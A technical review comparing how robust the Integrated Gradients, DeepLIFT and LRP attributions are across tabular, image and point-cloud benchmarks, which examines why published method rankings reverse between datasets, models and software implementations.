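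Tuning the settings for each dataset makes sense because a noise level that is harmless in one table may change most predictions in another. Vascotto and colleagues point out that copies too close to the original make every explanation look robust, while copies too far away make the comparison meaningless. They fix the share of copies that keep their class, which matters to users. They therefore measure how robust explanations are under the largest changes that leave most predictions the same. Those changes can be large for a network with well-separated classes, such as the mushroom classifier.

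This choice is a problem mainly for comparisons between datasets. Within each dataset, all three methods are tested with the same kind and strength of perturbation, so the tuning is not designed to favour any of them, but the result holds only for that strength. Integrated Gradients came last on Adult with a step of 0.05, and Vascotto and colleagues do not report whether it would also come last with a step of 0.01 or 0.15. If the ranking depends on the step, two datasets tested with different steps could produce opposite rankings even if the methods behaved identically on both.

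## The comparison on three network intrusion datasets

Vascotto and colleagues give almost no scores for individual methods, but Arreche and Abdallah report them for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP on three network intrusion datasets. In this field, a classifier labels each connection as normal traffic or a type of attack, and an analyst needs to know why it raised an alarm. The ranking of the methods changes between datasets and between tests. However, none of the tests measures how attributions respond to slight changes in the input, and some of the differences probably come from the software rather than the methods.

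### Data, networks and tests

CICIDS-2017 is simulated traffic from the University of New Brunswick. RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 contains real traffic, collected with the Romanian Education Network. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Units in each hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017 | 2,775,364 | 78 | 7 | 7 |
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | 31,433,875 | 29 | 3 | 128, 64, 32 |
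| NSL-KDD | 148,517 | 41 | 5 | 5 |

All three networks are fully connected and use ReLUs, but they differ greatly in size, and only the RoEduNet network has more than one hidden layer. Differences in results between datasets could therefore also come from the networks. None of the networks ends in a softmax, because iNNvestigate, the library that Arreche and Abdallah used for Integrated Gradients and LRP, could not handle one.

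The six criteria come from *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), which compared explanation methods on detectors of malware and software vulnerabilities. The criteria most relevant to a robustness ranking are stability, robustness and completeness. The other three are speed, how concentrated the scores are on a few features, and how much accuracy drops when the top features are removed.

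### Stability: the overlap between three runs

Arreche and Abdallah run each method three times and count the features that are among the top $k$ in every run. If $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are the three sets of top features, the stability score, which measures repeatability, is

$$\frac{|T_1\cap T_2\cap T_3|}{k}$$

The researchers set $k$ to 20 for CICIDS-2017 and NSL-KDD and to 5 for RoEduNet. The table gives their "global" scores, with the number of shared features in brackets. For these scores, they combine the attributions of many records into one feature ranking per run.

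| Method | CICIDS-2017 | RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.65 (13 of 20) | 1.00 (5 of 5) | 0.65 (13 of 20) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.60 (12 of 20) | 1.00 (5 of 5) | 0.65 (13 of 20) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 (11 of 20) | 1.00 (5 of 5) | 0.65 (13 of 20) |

For a single record, all three methods score 1.00 on every dataset.

On CICIDS-2017, LRP would have tied with DeepLIFT if one of its 13 shared features had slipped from 20th to 21st place in a single run. The researchers call LRP only marginally better. All three scores are far above chance, because three random sets of 20 out of 78 features would share only one or two.

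The perfect scores on RoEduNet are not comparable with the others. With $k=5$, the measure does not count changes in order below fifth place, so the three methods could differ in repeatability there and still get the same score.

Warnecke and colleagues also measure stability over three runs, but they average the overlap between pairs of runs. Three runs that share 13 of their top 20 features could score from 0.65 to 0.82 on that measure, depending on how many other features appear in exactly two of the runs.

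### What varied between the runs

Arreche and Abdallah describe the runs as identical, but none of the three methods has a random step, so identical runs would have scored 1.00 throughout. When Warnecke and colleagues explained the same samples three times, Integrated Gradients and LRP scored exactly 1.00 on all four of their detectors.

The most likely explanation is that each run used different records. Arreche and Abdallah do not state this directly, but they say the global scores are lower because a collection of samples is more likely to differ by chance than a single instance.

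They could also have retrained the network between runs, but the perfect scores for single records make this unlikely. Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks to imitate two of their detectors and explained the predictions with LRP. The top ten features for the imitations overlapped with those for the originals by only about 0.7 on Android malware and 0.55 on malicious PDF files. Retraining would probably have lowered the single-record scores in the intrusion study too, if the researchers ran both versions of the test the same way.

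The background samples for DeepLIFT may also have been chosen at random, but that would not explain why Integrated Gradients and LRP fell below 1.00 too.

The global scores therefore probably measure how much a combined feature order varies with which records are sampled. This variation depends on sample size as well as on the method, and Arreche and Abdallah do not report how many records they used per run. With larger samples, all three methods would probably have scored higher, and the gaps of one feature might have disappeared.

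### Robustness: finding the feature behind a biased model

The robustness test adapts an attack that Slack and colleagues devised against LIME and SHAP. Arreche and Abdallah train one network to rely on a single feature, such as the duration of a connection. They then train a manipulated network that also receives an unrelated feature with random values. For 100 records, they count how often the biased feature and the unrelated one appear among the top three features. A method does well if the biased feature stays in the top three and the unrelated one seldom appears there.

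All three methods put the biased feature first for the simple biased network. The manipulated network separates them:

- **Integrated Gradients** puts the biased feature in the first two places about 40% of the time on CICIDS-2017, and in second place about 60% of the time on RoEduNet. The unrelated feature also appears often on both datasets.
- **DeepLIFT** puts the biased feature in third place almost every time on RoEduNet and hardly ever shows the unrelated one. On CICIDS-2017, the biased feature appears in second and third place about 30% of the time.
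- **LRP** shows the biased feature in all three places on CICIDS-2017, most often in third. On NSL-KDD it shows it in any of the three places less than 10% of the time.

Arreche and Abdallah name Integrated Gradients the most robust method overall, slightly ahead of LRP, although it comes last for stability. They add that one could argue for DeepLIFT on RoEduNet. Integrated Gradients does best in the robustness test on CICIDS-2017, the only dataset where it came last for stability.

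Integrated Gradients ranks the biased feature higher on RoEduNet, while DeepLIFT shows it more reliably and is less affected by the unrelated feature. The researchers have no rule for combining these results into one score, so which method is judged more robust depends on how much weight a reader gives each result.

The unrelated feature is also hard to interpret. If the manipulated network uses it, an attribution that includes it is correct. The test therefore measures something closer to faithfulness than to robustness.

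It may also be a poor test of resistance to the original attack. According to Warnecke and colleagues, that attack works because LIME and SHAP query the model with altered inputs that look unlike real data. An attacker can recognise these inputs and answer them with a different model. LRP uses only the original input, so it cannot be fooled in this way.

Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in the same field. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, they found that DeepLIFT consistently outperformed the other methods they tested, and they described its performance as robust.

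### Completeness: changing the two top features

The word "completeness" has three meanings in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to mean that the scores add up to the change in the output. Warnecke and colleagues call a method complete if it can produce a usable explanation for every possible input. Arreche and Abdallah use the word for a test of whether changing the highest-scoring features changes the predicted class.

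They start with the top feature and move its value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the class changes, they count the explanation as valid. Otherwise they set the feature to $|x-1|$, where $x$ is its original value, and do the same with the second feature. They stop after two features because iNNvestigate used too much memory. The table gives the percentage of valid explanations among 100 records of each class.

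| Dataset | Class | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | Normal | 0 | 90 | 96 |
| | Denial of service | 24 | 84 | 99 |
| | Port scan | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| CICIDS-2017 | Normal | 87 | 40 | 81 |
| | Denial of service | 43 | 83 | 97 |
| | Port scan | 98 | 31 | 0 |
| | Bot | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| | Brute force | 100 | 31 | 81 |
| | Infiltration | 98 | 3 | 0 |
| | Web attack | 100 | 2 | 2 |
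| NSL-KDD | Normal | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| | Denial of service | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| | Probe | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| | User to root | 13 | 46 | 20 |
| | Remote to local | 30 | 34 | 33 |

DeepLIFT is far behind on every RoEduNet class but leads on six of the seven CICIDS-2017 classes. With each class weighted equally, it averages 8% on RoEduNet, against 90% for Integrated Gradients and 98% for LRP. On CICIDS-2017, it averages 86%, against 27% for Integrated Gradients and 44% for LRP. No method is clearly best on NSL-KDD.

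Sampling error cannot explain a reversal this large. With 100 records, each percentage has a standard error of at most five points, which is enough to explain the differences on remote-to-local attacks (30%, 34% and 33%) but not a gap between 0% and 90%.

The test measures whether changing two features is enough to change a prediction. The test is related to faithfulness, because changing features that the network does not use would have no effect. But a correct attribution can also fail the test if the prediction rests on ten features with small contributions, or if the record is far from any other class. This may be why all the methods score low on NSL-KDD. Changing two randomly chosen features would have shown how easily each network's prediction changes, but Arreche and Abdallah report no such control.

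On RoEduNet, the high scores of Integrated Gradients and LRP are consistent with their feature rankings. Both rank the total number of exported flows first and the system's uptime at the last packet second. These are running counters, so they may reveal when a connection took place rather than what it did. DeepLIFT ranks the flow count only tenth. If the network learned to recognise attacks by when they were recorded, the rankings from Integrated Gradients and LRP would correctly reflect this, unlike DeepLIFT's.

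The percentages are more reliable than the paper's summary table, which lists DeepLIFT among the best methods for completeness on RoEduNet even though it scored 0%, 24% and 0%.

The completeness test could also have provided some evidence about robustness. Arreche and Abdallah recomputed the attributions after each change and noticed that the attributions changed even when the predicted class did not, but they do not report by how much. Even those figures would not have shown how the attributions respond to slight changes, because the test moves a feature through its whole range.

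### How much comes from the software

Arreche and Abdallah computed DeepLIFT with the SHAP library's DeepExplainer, which averages over background samples. They do not report the number of background samples, the baseline and number of steps for Integrated Gradients, or the rule for LRP.

These settings matter most on CICIDS-2017 and NSL-KDD, where the networks have a single hidden layer. For the logits of such a network, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and exactly computed Integrated Gradients give the same attributions if both use the same baseline or average over the same background samples.

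The lack of a softmax suggests that the explained outputs were logits. If so, the difference between 100% for DeepLIFT and 2% for Integrated Gradients on web attacks must come from how the researchers applied the methods, for example from different baselines, too few steps, or explanations of different classes. The difference is therefore not evidence about the two methods in general.

The published lists of top features also suggest that the software affects the rankings. On CICIDS-2017, Integrated Gradients and LRP, which come from the same library, have the same top five features in the same order. Their top feature, the minimum segment size in the forward direction, is not in DeepLIFT's top ten, although in theory DeepLIFT should match Integrated Gradients. The pattern is less clear on NSL-KDD, where DeepLIFT shares three of its top five features with LRP but only one with Integrated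 Gradients.

The researchers also combined DeepLIFT's scores differently from those of the other two methods. For Integrated Gradients and LRP, they added up each feature's scores over all records, so positive and negative scores cancel out. For DeepLIFT, they took the feature order from SHAP's summary plot, which normally sorts features by average absolute score. A feature that scores +0.5 for half the records and −0.5 for the other half would get zero under the first procedure and 0.5 under the second. This difference could affect the global stability scores as well as the feature lists.

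The running times are another sign that the study tested a particular implementation of DeepLIFT. Explaining 10,000 NSL-KDD records took 1,380 seconds with DeepLIFT, 0.7 seconds with Integrated Gradients and 0.3 seconds with LRP. DeepLIFT is normally faster than Integrated Gradients, so the extra time probably comes from DeepExplainer and its background samples.

### Missing error estimates

Arreche and Abdallah report no uncertainty for any of their scores, and their accuracy test on CICIDS-2017 suggests that chance may affect the scores considerably. They train and test the network without the features that a method ranks highest, and count a large loss of accuracy in the method's favour. They report that accuracy fell from about 0.85 to 0.79 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but stayed the same or rose for LRP. However, Integrated Gradients and LRP have the same top five features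 on this dataset. Removing those five leaves the same data for both methods, so any difference in accuracy at that point comes from the training.

Repeating the tests on several networks per dataset would have shown how large such fluctuations are and helped to separate the effect of the data from that of the network. Arreche and Abdallah suggest that DeepLIFT may do better on datasets like RoEduNet, which has fewer classes, fewer features and many more records. However, RoEduNet is also the only dataset with a deeper network, which could equally be the reason.

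The evidence that DeepLIFT does better on RoEduNet is weak. The summary table lists it among the best methods there for four of the six criteria, but it ties with two other methods on stability, and the completeness result conflicts with its own percentages. Of the other two criteria, the researchers call DeepLIFT's advantage in the concentration of scores marginal, and its lead in the robustness test is arguable.

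## What larger benchmarks show about dataset and model

Larger benchmarks can separate the effects of dataset and network better than the intrusion study can, because they run the same kind of network on many datasets or two kinds of model on the same dataset. But few of them include all three methods, and some measure accuracy rather than robustness.

### Integrated Gradients under two kinds of model

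OpenXAI compares six explanation methods on seven real datasets and one synthetic dataset. The six include Integrated Gradients but not DeepLIFT or LRP. Agarwal and colleagues trained two models on each dataset: a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

The table gives their relative output stability, which compares the change in an attribution with the change in the predicted probabilities. The values are logarithms, and lower values mean more robust attributions. "IG" stands for Integrated Gradients, and "gradient" means the plain gradient, not multiplied by the feature's value.

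| Dataset | Logistic regression: IG | Logistic regression: gradient | Network: IG | Network: gradient | Network: gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.70 | 0.85 | 5.79 ± 0.39 | 5.47 ± 0.48 | 5.33 ± 0.37 |
| German Credit | −1.20 | −0.21 | 4.34 ± 0.36 | 3.24 ± 0.43 | 3.96 ± 0.21 |
| HELOC | −0.42 | 1.89 | 4.10 ± 0.18 | 4.49 ± 0.50 | 5.32 ± 0.33 |
| Adult | 0.23 | 2.34 | 3.38 ± 0.07 | 3.58 ± 0.33 | 4.20 ± 0.17 |
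| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.06 | 1.86 | 3.86 ± 0.30 | 4.30 ± 0.53 | 5.46 ± 0.42 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.27 | 2.86 | 4.40 ± 0.26 | 4.22 ± 0.55 | 5.57 ± 0.48 |
| Pima (diabetes) | −3.20 | −2.04 | 2.91 ± 0.15 | 8.42 ± 0.99 | 8.72 ± 0.99 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | −0.30 | 0.80 | 5.34 ± 0.33 | 4.50 ± 0.37 | 4.87 ± 0.29 |

With logistic regression, Integrated Gradients is the most robust method on all eight tables. With the network, it comes first on four, second on one and third on three. The remaining methods (SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) are much less robust in every case.

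The clean sweep under logistic regression owes much to a setting. Agarwal and colleagues switched off the multiplication by $x_i-x'_i$, so their version of Integrated Gradients is only the average gradient along the line from the baseline. For a logistic regression with weights $w$ and predicted probability $p$, that average is

$$w\,\frac{p(x)-p(x')}{w\cdot(x-x')}$$

which is the same vector of weights for every record, multiplied by a single number. The feature order by absolute score therefore never changes, and a rank correlation would be perfect for every copy. The plain gradient is also a multiple of $w$, so the comparison between the two only shows how quickly their multipliers change. It says little about the full method, whose scores also depend on the feature values.

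For the neural network, most of the differences are too small to interpret. On five of the eight datasets, the gap between Integrated Gradients and the method closest to it is smaller than the standard error of the difference, assuming independent errors. On German Credit and Framingham, Integrated Gradients comes third, about two standard errors behind the best method.

Pima is the only table with a large gap, and that gap may come from a single patient. The plain gradient's value there has an error of 0.99, and an error close to 1 on the logarithm of an average usually means that one record accounts for almost all of the average. Integrated Gradients leads the plain gradient by 4.27 to 4.78 when averaged over all eight networks, but without Pima the plain gradient leads by 4.26 to 4.46.

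The best method also doesn't depend on the dataset when measured by relative representation stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the first hidden layer. Integrated Gradients ranks first on this measure for all eight networks.

Gradient times input is the closest method to LRP in this benchmark, because LRP with a negligible $\epsilon$ gives the same attributions when applied to the logits of a ReLU network. The match is only rough here because these networks end in a softmax. Gradient times input beats Integrated Gradients on three of the eight tables, but the comparison is uneven because only gradient times input includes the feature values.

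### A different winner from the same research group

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, Agarwal and colleagues had tested nearly the same methods on German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, again including Integrated Gradients but not DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation. They used logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer, and tested 100 records from each dataset. SmoothGrad gave the most robust explanations under the representation and output measures, ahead of the other methods by 12.7% on average.

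In OpenXAI, SmoothGrad ranks near the bottom. On Adult, its output stability under the network is 17.08, worse than the 14.75 for random scores. The datasets overlap, so differences in procedure probably explain the reversal. The noise level fell from 0.05 to 0.00001, the formulas changed, and the network gained a layer. The noise level alone could account for much of the reversal, because SmoothGrad draws random samples, and dividing even a small sampling difference by a step of 0.00001 produces a huge score. SHAP and LIME also draw samples, and they do badly in OpenXAI as well.

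Integrated Gradients has no random step, so it avoids this penalty. Its lead over SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME in OpenXAI therefore partly reflects its repeatability.

### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on about 50 tables

In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) use far more datasets, about 50 tables for classification and regression with between 3 and 359 features. They include Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT but not LRP. Their networks have three layers of 128 units, and they repeat sampling, training and evaluation with five random seeds.

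The robustness measure is maximum sensitivity, where lower values mean greater robustness. On Diamonds, a regression table of 43,152 stones, it was 0.068 for Integrated Gradients and 0.073 for DeepLIFT after multiplication by 100, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.002 across the seeds. Integrated Gradients was slightly more robust on this dataset, but DeepLIFT was more robust on Adult and on the Polish frost data. Differences in scale probably don't explain this gap, because both methods divide up the same change in output if they share a baseline.

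However, Sithakoul and colleagues drew the copies from a sphere whose radius is the average distance between records in the dataset, so a copy of the loan applicant could differ from the original as much as a typical other applicant does. They did not test slight changes, such as €100 more debt, and both methods may respond differently to those.

For networks, saliency (the absolute value of the plain gradient) was the most robust method on 52% of the tables, and a sampling version of SHAP was the most robust on 38%. The most robust method therefore varies between datasets, at least by this measure. Saliency may rank first in some cases because of scale, since its scores leave out the distance from the baseline and maximum sensitivity does not correct for that.

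Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two other methods together account for only the remaining 10% or so of first places. Counts of first places can't show whether Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT usually ranks higher. Sithakoul and colleagues publish further results by dataset on GitHub, which would allow that comparison.

### Scaling, encoding and effect size

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) includes all three methods in a simulation. The simulation measures how well attributions match known effects rather than how robust they are, but it also shows that preparing the same data differently can make the methods agree more or less.

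They generated tables in which the outcome is a sum of separate effects:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1g(X_1)+\dots+\beta_pg(X_p)+\varepsilon$$

The function $g$ is linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous for numerical features. For categorical features, it assigns the categories evenly spaced effects from −1 to 1. For each setting, Koenen and Wright trained 200 ReLU networks with three hidden layers. They then correlated each feature's true effects with its attributions across 1,000 test records.

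Scaling mattered most for methods that use zero as their baseline, explicitly or implicitly. With standardised columns, zero is the average, and most methods agreed well on linear effects. With raw columns, or columns divided by their largest absolute value, zero can be far from the average, and the attributions became less accurate and less consistent, especially for non-linear effects. Using each feature's mean as the baseline corrected this for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but that option is not available for LRP.

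For categorical features, the researchers tried integer labels, one-hot columns, one-hot columns with one category left out, and binary codes. They added up the scores of each feature's columns. Integer labels caused the same problem as poor scaling, and the mean baseline again helped. With one-hot columns, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the LRP rules with zero or small $\epsilon$ mostly agreed. LRP's alpha-beta rule did much worse in many settings, so whether LRP agrees with the other methods depends on the rule.

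Koenen and Wright studied effect size using 12 features, four each with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT matched strong effects better than weak ones, which makes sense because a network also learns strong effects better. LRP without $\epsilon$ reached only moderate correlations on non-linear effects, even strong ones. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule was particularly accurate for binary and categorical features.

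Some of the error comes from the networks. On standardised data, they explained about 91% of the variance in the outcome for linear effects but only 60% for discontinuous ones. An attribution can describe such a network correctly and still differ from the true effect.

Methods can also rank features differently even when their scores correlate highly. If a method adds a constant to all of a feature's scores, their correlation with the true effects stays the same, but the feature's rank may change in every record. On COMPAS, Koenen and Wright found that most methods' scores for a given feature correlated highly across defendants, but these methods ranked the features differently for individual defendants. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of baseline.

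Vascotto and colleagues standardised their columns, OpenXAI scales each column by its minimum and maximum, and BEExAI uses quantiles, so a difference between two benchmarks may come from how the researchers prepared the tables. Koenen and Wright's tables have no correlated features and no interactions, so the methods may differ more on real tables.

### Accuracy on tables with known attributions

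*AGOP-IxG*, by Raj Kiran Gupta Katakam, also uses synthetic tables and measures accuracy rather than robustness. It includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP's DeepExplainer, which is based on DeepLIFT, but not plain DeepLIFT or LRP.

Each synthetic table has 5,000 records, three classes and 20 features, only five or six of which affect the class. The table below gives the Spearman correlation between the true feature ranking and each method's ranking, averaged over four random seeds. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient using patterns in the training data.

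| Method | Linear | Sparse non-linear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DeepExplainer | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Integrated Gradients ranks below DeepExplainer on all three tables, while LIME drops from second to last. On the interaction table, Integrated Gradients gives 53% of its total absolute score to features that have no effect on the class.

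That figure could overstate the method's errors. On this table, the networks fitted their training data perfectly but classified only 84% of the test records correctly. They may have used the irrelevant features to memorise noise, in which case an attribution should include those features. Agarwal and colleagues raise the same objection to synthetic benchmarks in general, that the true explanation of the data may differ from that of the model.

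The definition of the true attributions also favours some methods. For the two non-linear tables, Katakam computed them as gradient times input on the function that generated the classes. For a term $x^2$, this gives $2x^2$, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $x^2$. Integrated Gradients could therefore rank the features differently from the "true" order even if the network had learned the function exactly.

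Katakam also tested the methods on two real tabular datasets by removing the features with the highest average scores and retraining the network. A lower area under the accuracy curve means the removed features mattered more. Integrated Gradients did best of the five methods on Adult, at 0.394, but came fourth on Credit Card Default, at 0.381. DeepExplainer came fourth on Adult, at 0.397, and second on Credit Card Default, at 0.376. The order of these two methods reverses between the datasets, but the margins are so small that Katakam concludes no method dominates.

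### Images, scans and point clouds

The largest comparison that includes all three methods is LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues present in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It evaluates 17 methods with 20 measures on images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, but not on tabular data. Each type of data has three datasets and three network architectures. For each measure, the researchers combined the scores from all the datasets and networks and then ranked the methods.

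The table shows the average rank over six robustness measures, where 1 is best. Only 14 methods apply to point clouds.

| Data | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 8.3 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Volumes | 6.8 | 8.2 | 11.3 |
| Point clouds | 7.3 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

LRP is the least robust of the three methods on images and volumes but the most robust on point clouds. Integrated Gradients is more robust than DeepLIFT on all three data types, the opposite of what Vascotto and colleagues found on Adult and the frost data.

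The measures behind these averages disagree strongly. On volumes, LRP ranks first of all 17 methods by the local Lipschitz estimate and last by all three relative stability measures. On images, Integrated Gradients ranks first by both the Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity, but 11th or 12th by the relative measures. The scale of the attributions probably contributes to this disagreement, because only the relative measures correct for it.

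Klein and colleagues tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. On images, the robustness measures passed this test in 11% of dataset-network combinations for Integrated Gradients, 33% for LRP and none for DeepLIFT.

The choice of baselines can matter more than the choice between methods. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines, has an average robustness rank of 4.2 on images, better than the 8.3 for the single-baseline version. On point clouds the two rank about the same, at 7.5 and 7.3 respectively.

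In the LATEC benchmark, Klein and colleagues found that, within one type of data, method rankings usually carry over to other datasets and architectures. LRP is an exception. Its results differed considerably between convolutional networks and transformers, but the benchmark used the gamma and epsilon rules for convolutional networks and a rule that passes on only positive contributions for transformers. It therefore can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the rule.

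### Stability of a model or of a pair

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. Their experiment uses LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which turn the activations and gradients of a convolutional layer into a heat map. It does not include any of the three methods compared in this report.

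The study trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each image's heat maps from before and after fine-tuning. "Stability" here means that an explanation changes little when the network changes, not when the input does. The comparison included only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning.

Their main measure is overlap, which is the area both maps highlight divided by the area at least one highlights. They also report the correlation between the two maps.

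| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has a higher overlap score than DenseNet201 under LayerCAM (0.777 versus 0.699) but a lower one under Grad-CAM++ (0.643 versus 0.690). All three networks have an AUC, a measure of how well they separate the classes, above 0.99, so this reversal could not be predicted from their predictive performance.

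The reversal is in the order of the networks. LayerCAM has a higher overlap than Grad-CAM++ on every network, with a gap ranging from 0.009 on DenseNet201 to 0.136 on ResNet50V2. By correlation, however, LayerCAM leads only on DenseNet201, and Grad-CAM++ leads on the other two networks.

The ranking of the networks also depends on the measure of similarity. Elangovan and Ting describe ResNet50V2 as unstable under both methods, and it does rank last both times by overlap, but it ranks first both times by correlation. Their argument for naming the method therefore also applies to the measure. The standard deviations they report describe variation between images, so they do not show whether the reversal would persist if the networks were retrained.

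### From images to tables

The mathematics of the three methods applies to tables as well as images. Whether the methods give the same scores depends on the network and the baseline, whatever the inputs represent. Measures that depend on the scale of the scores also depend on it for any kind of data.

The ranking of the methods changes with the type of data. Among the three, LRP ranked last on images but first on point clouds, and tables differ from both. Pixels share a scale and are strongly correlated with their neighbours, while a table may combine euros, years and one-hot categories. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ need convolutional layers, so they cannot be applied to the fully connected networks in the tabular studies.

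LATEC's finding that rankings are similar across datasets is also weaker evidence for tables. Klein and colleagues expect a choice of method to transfer "if data dimensionality and characteristics are not too distinct". Images resized for the same network meet that condition more easily than tables do. The tables in BEExAI alone differ more than a hundredfold in number of features, and some are purely numerical while others include categories.

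## Why the order of the methods changes

The robustness ranking can reverse on a single network when nothing changes except where the data lie. Take a network with two features, two ReLUs and a zero baseline:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1)$$

Here $x_1$ is fixed at 1. When $x_2$ is above 1, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give the attribution $(x_1,\,x_2-1)$, while LRP under the epsilon rule, with $\epsilon=0$ and the bias in the denominator, gives $(x_1,x_2)$. When $x_2$ is below 1, the second unit is off and all three methods give $x_2$ a score of zero.

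The table shows two records, each with four altered copies.

| $x_2$ | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 (first record) | (1, 1.02) | (1, 2.02) |
| 1.97 | (1, 0.97) | (1, 1.97) |
| 1.99 | (1, 0.99) | (1, 1.99) |
| 2.01 | (1, 1.01) | (1, 2.01) |
| 2.05 | (1, 1.05) | (1, 2.05) |
| 1.02 (second record) | (1, 0.02) | (1, 1.02) |
| 0.97 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.99 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
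| 1.01 | (1, 0.01) | (1, 1.01) |
| 1.05 | (1, 0.05) | (1, 1.05) |

With two features, the Spearman correlation is 1 if a copy keeps the record's feature order and −1 if it reverses that order. Around the first record, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT reverse the order in two of the four copies, so their correlations average 0, while LRP's average 1. Around the second record, LRP's correlations average 0 and those of the other two methods average 1.

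A dataset can contain both kinds of record. Suppose 30% of the records in a table resemble the second record, 10% resemble the first, and every method is perfectly robust on the rest. LRP then averages 0.7 and the other two methods average 0.9. If the two shares were swapped, LRP would score higher by the same margin, on the same network.

DeepLIFT can also differ from the other two methods. An example is the two-layer network used earlier to compute the three attributions, when $x_1$ stays at 2 and $x_2$ moves from 0.95 to 1.05.

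| Method | $x_2=0.95$ | $x_2=1.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (0.64, 0.31) | (0.69, 0.36) |
| DeepLIFT | (0.49, 0.46) | (0.51, 0.54) |
| LRP, $\epsilon=0$ | (2, 0.95) | (2, 1.05) |

Only DeepLIFT changes its feature order at $x_2=1$, where its second score, $x_2^2/(1+x_2)$, overtakes its first, $x_2/(1+x_2)$. Around the input (2, 2), however, Integrated Gradients and LRP change their order and DeepLIFT doesn't. The inputs where two features swap ranks differ between methods, and each method's average robustness depends on how many records lie near its own.

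### What is proved and what is measured

Nine causes could move records towards or away from these places, or move the places themselves. In the table, "proved" means that a formula or a worked example shows the cause can change how the methods rank.

| Cause | Can it change the ranking? | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ReLU kinks | Proved | LRP's jumps measured on images |
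| Near-ties between features | Proved | None on the ranking |
| Baseline and standardisation | Proved | Effect on accuracy measured on tables |
| Share of categorical columns | Plausible | None that isolates it |
| Saturated softmax outputs | Proved for a sigmoid | None that isolates it |
| Depth and activation | Proved for depth | Smoother networks measured on images |
| LRP rule | Proved | Measured on images |
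| Perturbation settings | Proved | Effect on single methods measured on tables |
| Chance | Proved | Rarely estimated |

None of the tabular comparisons by Vascotto and colleagues, Arreche and Abdallah, or Sithakoul and colleagues reports how the order of all three methods changed when one cause varied and the others stayed fixed. Any of the nine causes could therefore still explain a particular published reversal.

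### Distance from the kinks

LRP failed around the second record because its score for $x_2$ jumps from 0 to 1 as the second unit switches on. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) proved in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that LRP with $\epsilon=0$ jumps in this way across an isolated kink, while the z⁺ rule stays continuous. In their tests on VGG-16, an image classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP attribution by 1.5% with $\epsilon=0$ and by 0.06% to 0.11% under the other rules they tried.

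A jump in one feature's score changes the feature order only if that score passes another feature's score. With $x_1=1.5$, the score for $x_2$ would still jump from 0 to 1, but $x_1$ would remain first.

Kinks can also make the attributions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT jump. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ arises naturally in ReLU networks. For positive inputs, a network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$. With a zero baseline, all three methods give the whole output to the larger feature, so the attributions are (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) but (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). The kink runs through the baseline, so the straight line from baseline to input lies on one side of it, and a small change in the input that crosses the kink moves the whole line to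 the other side.

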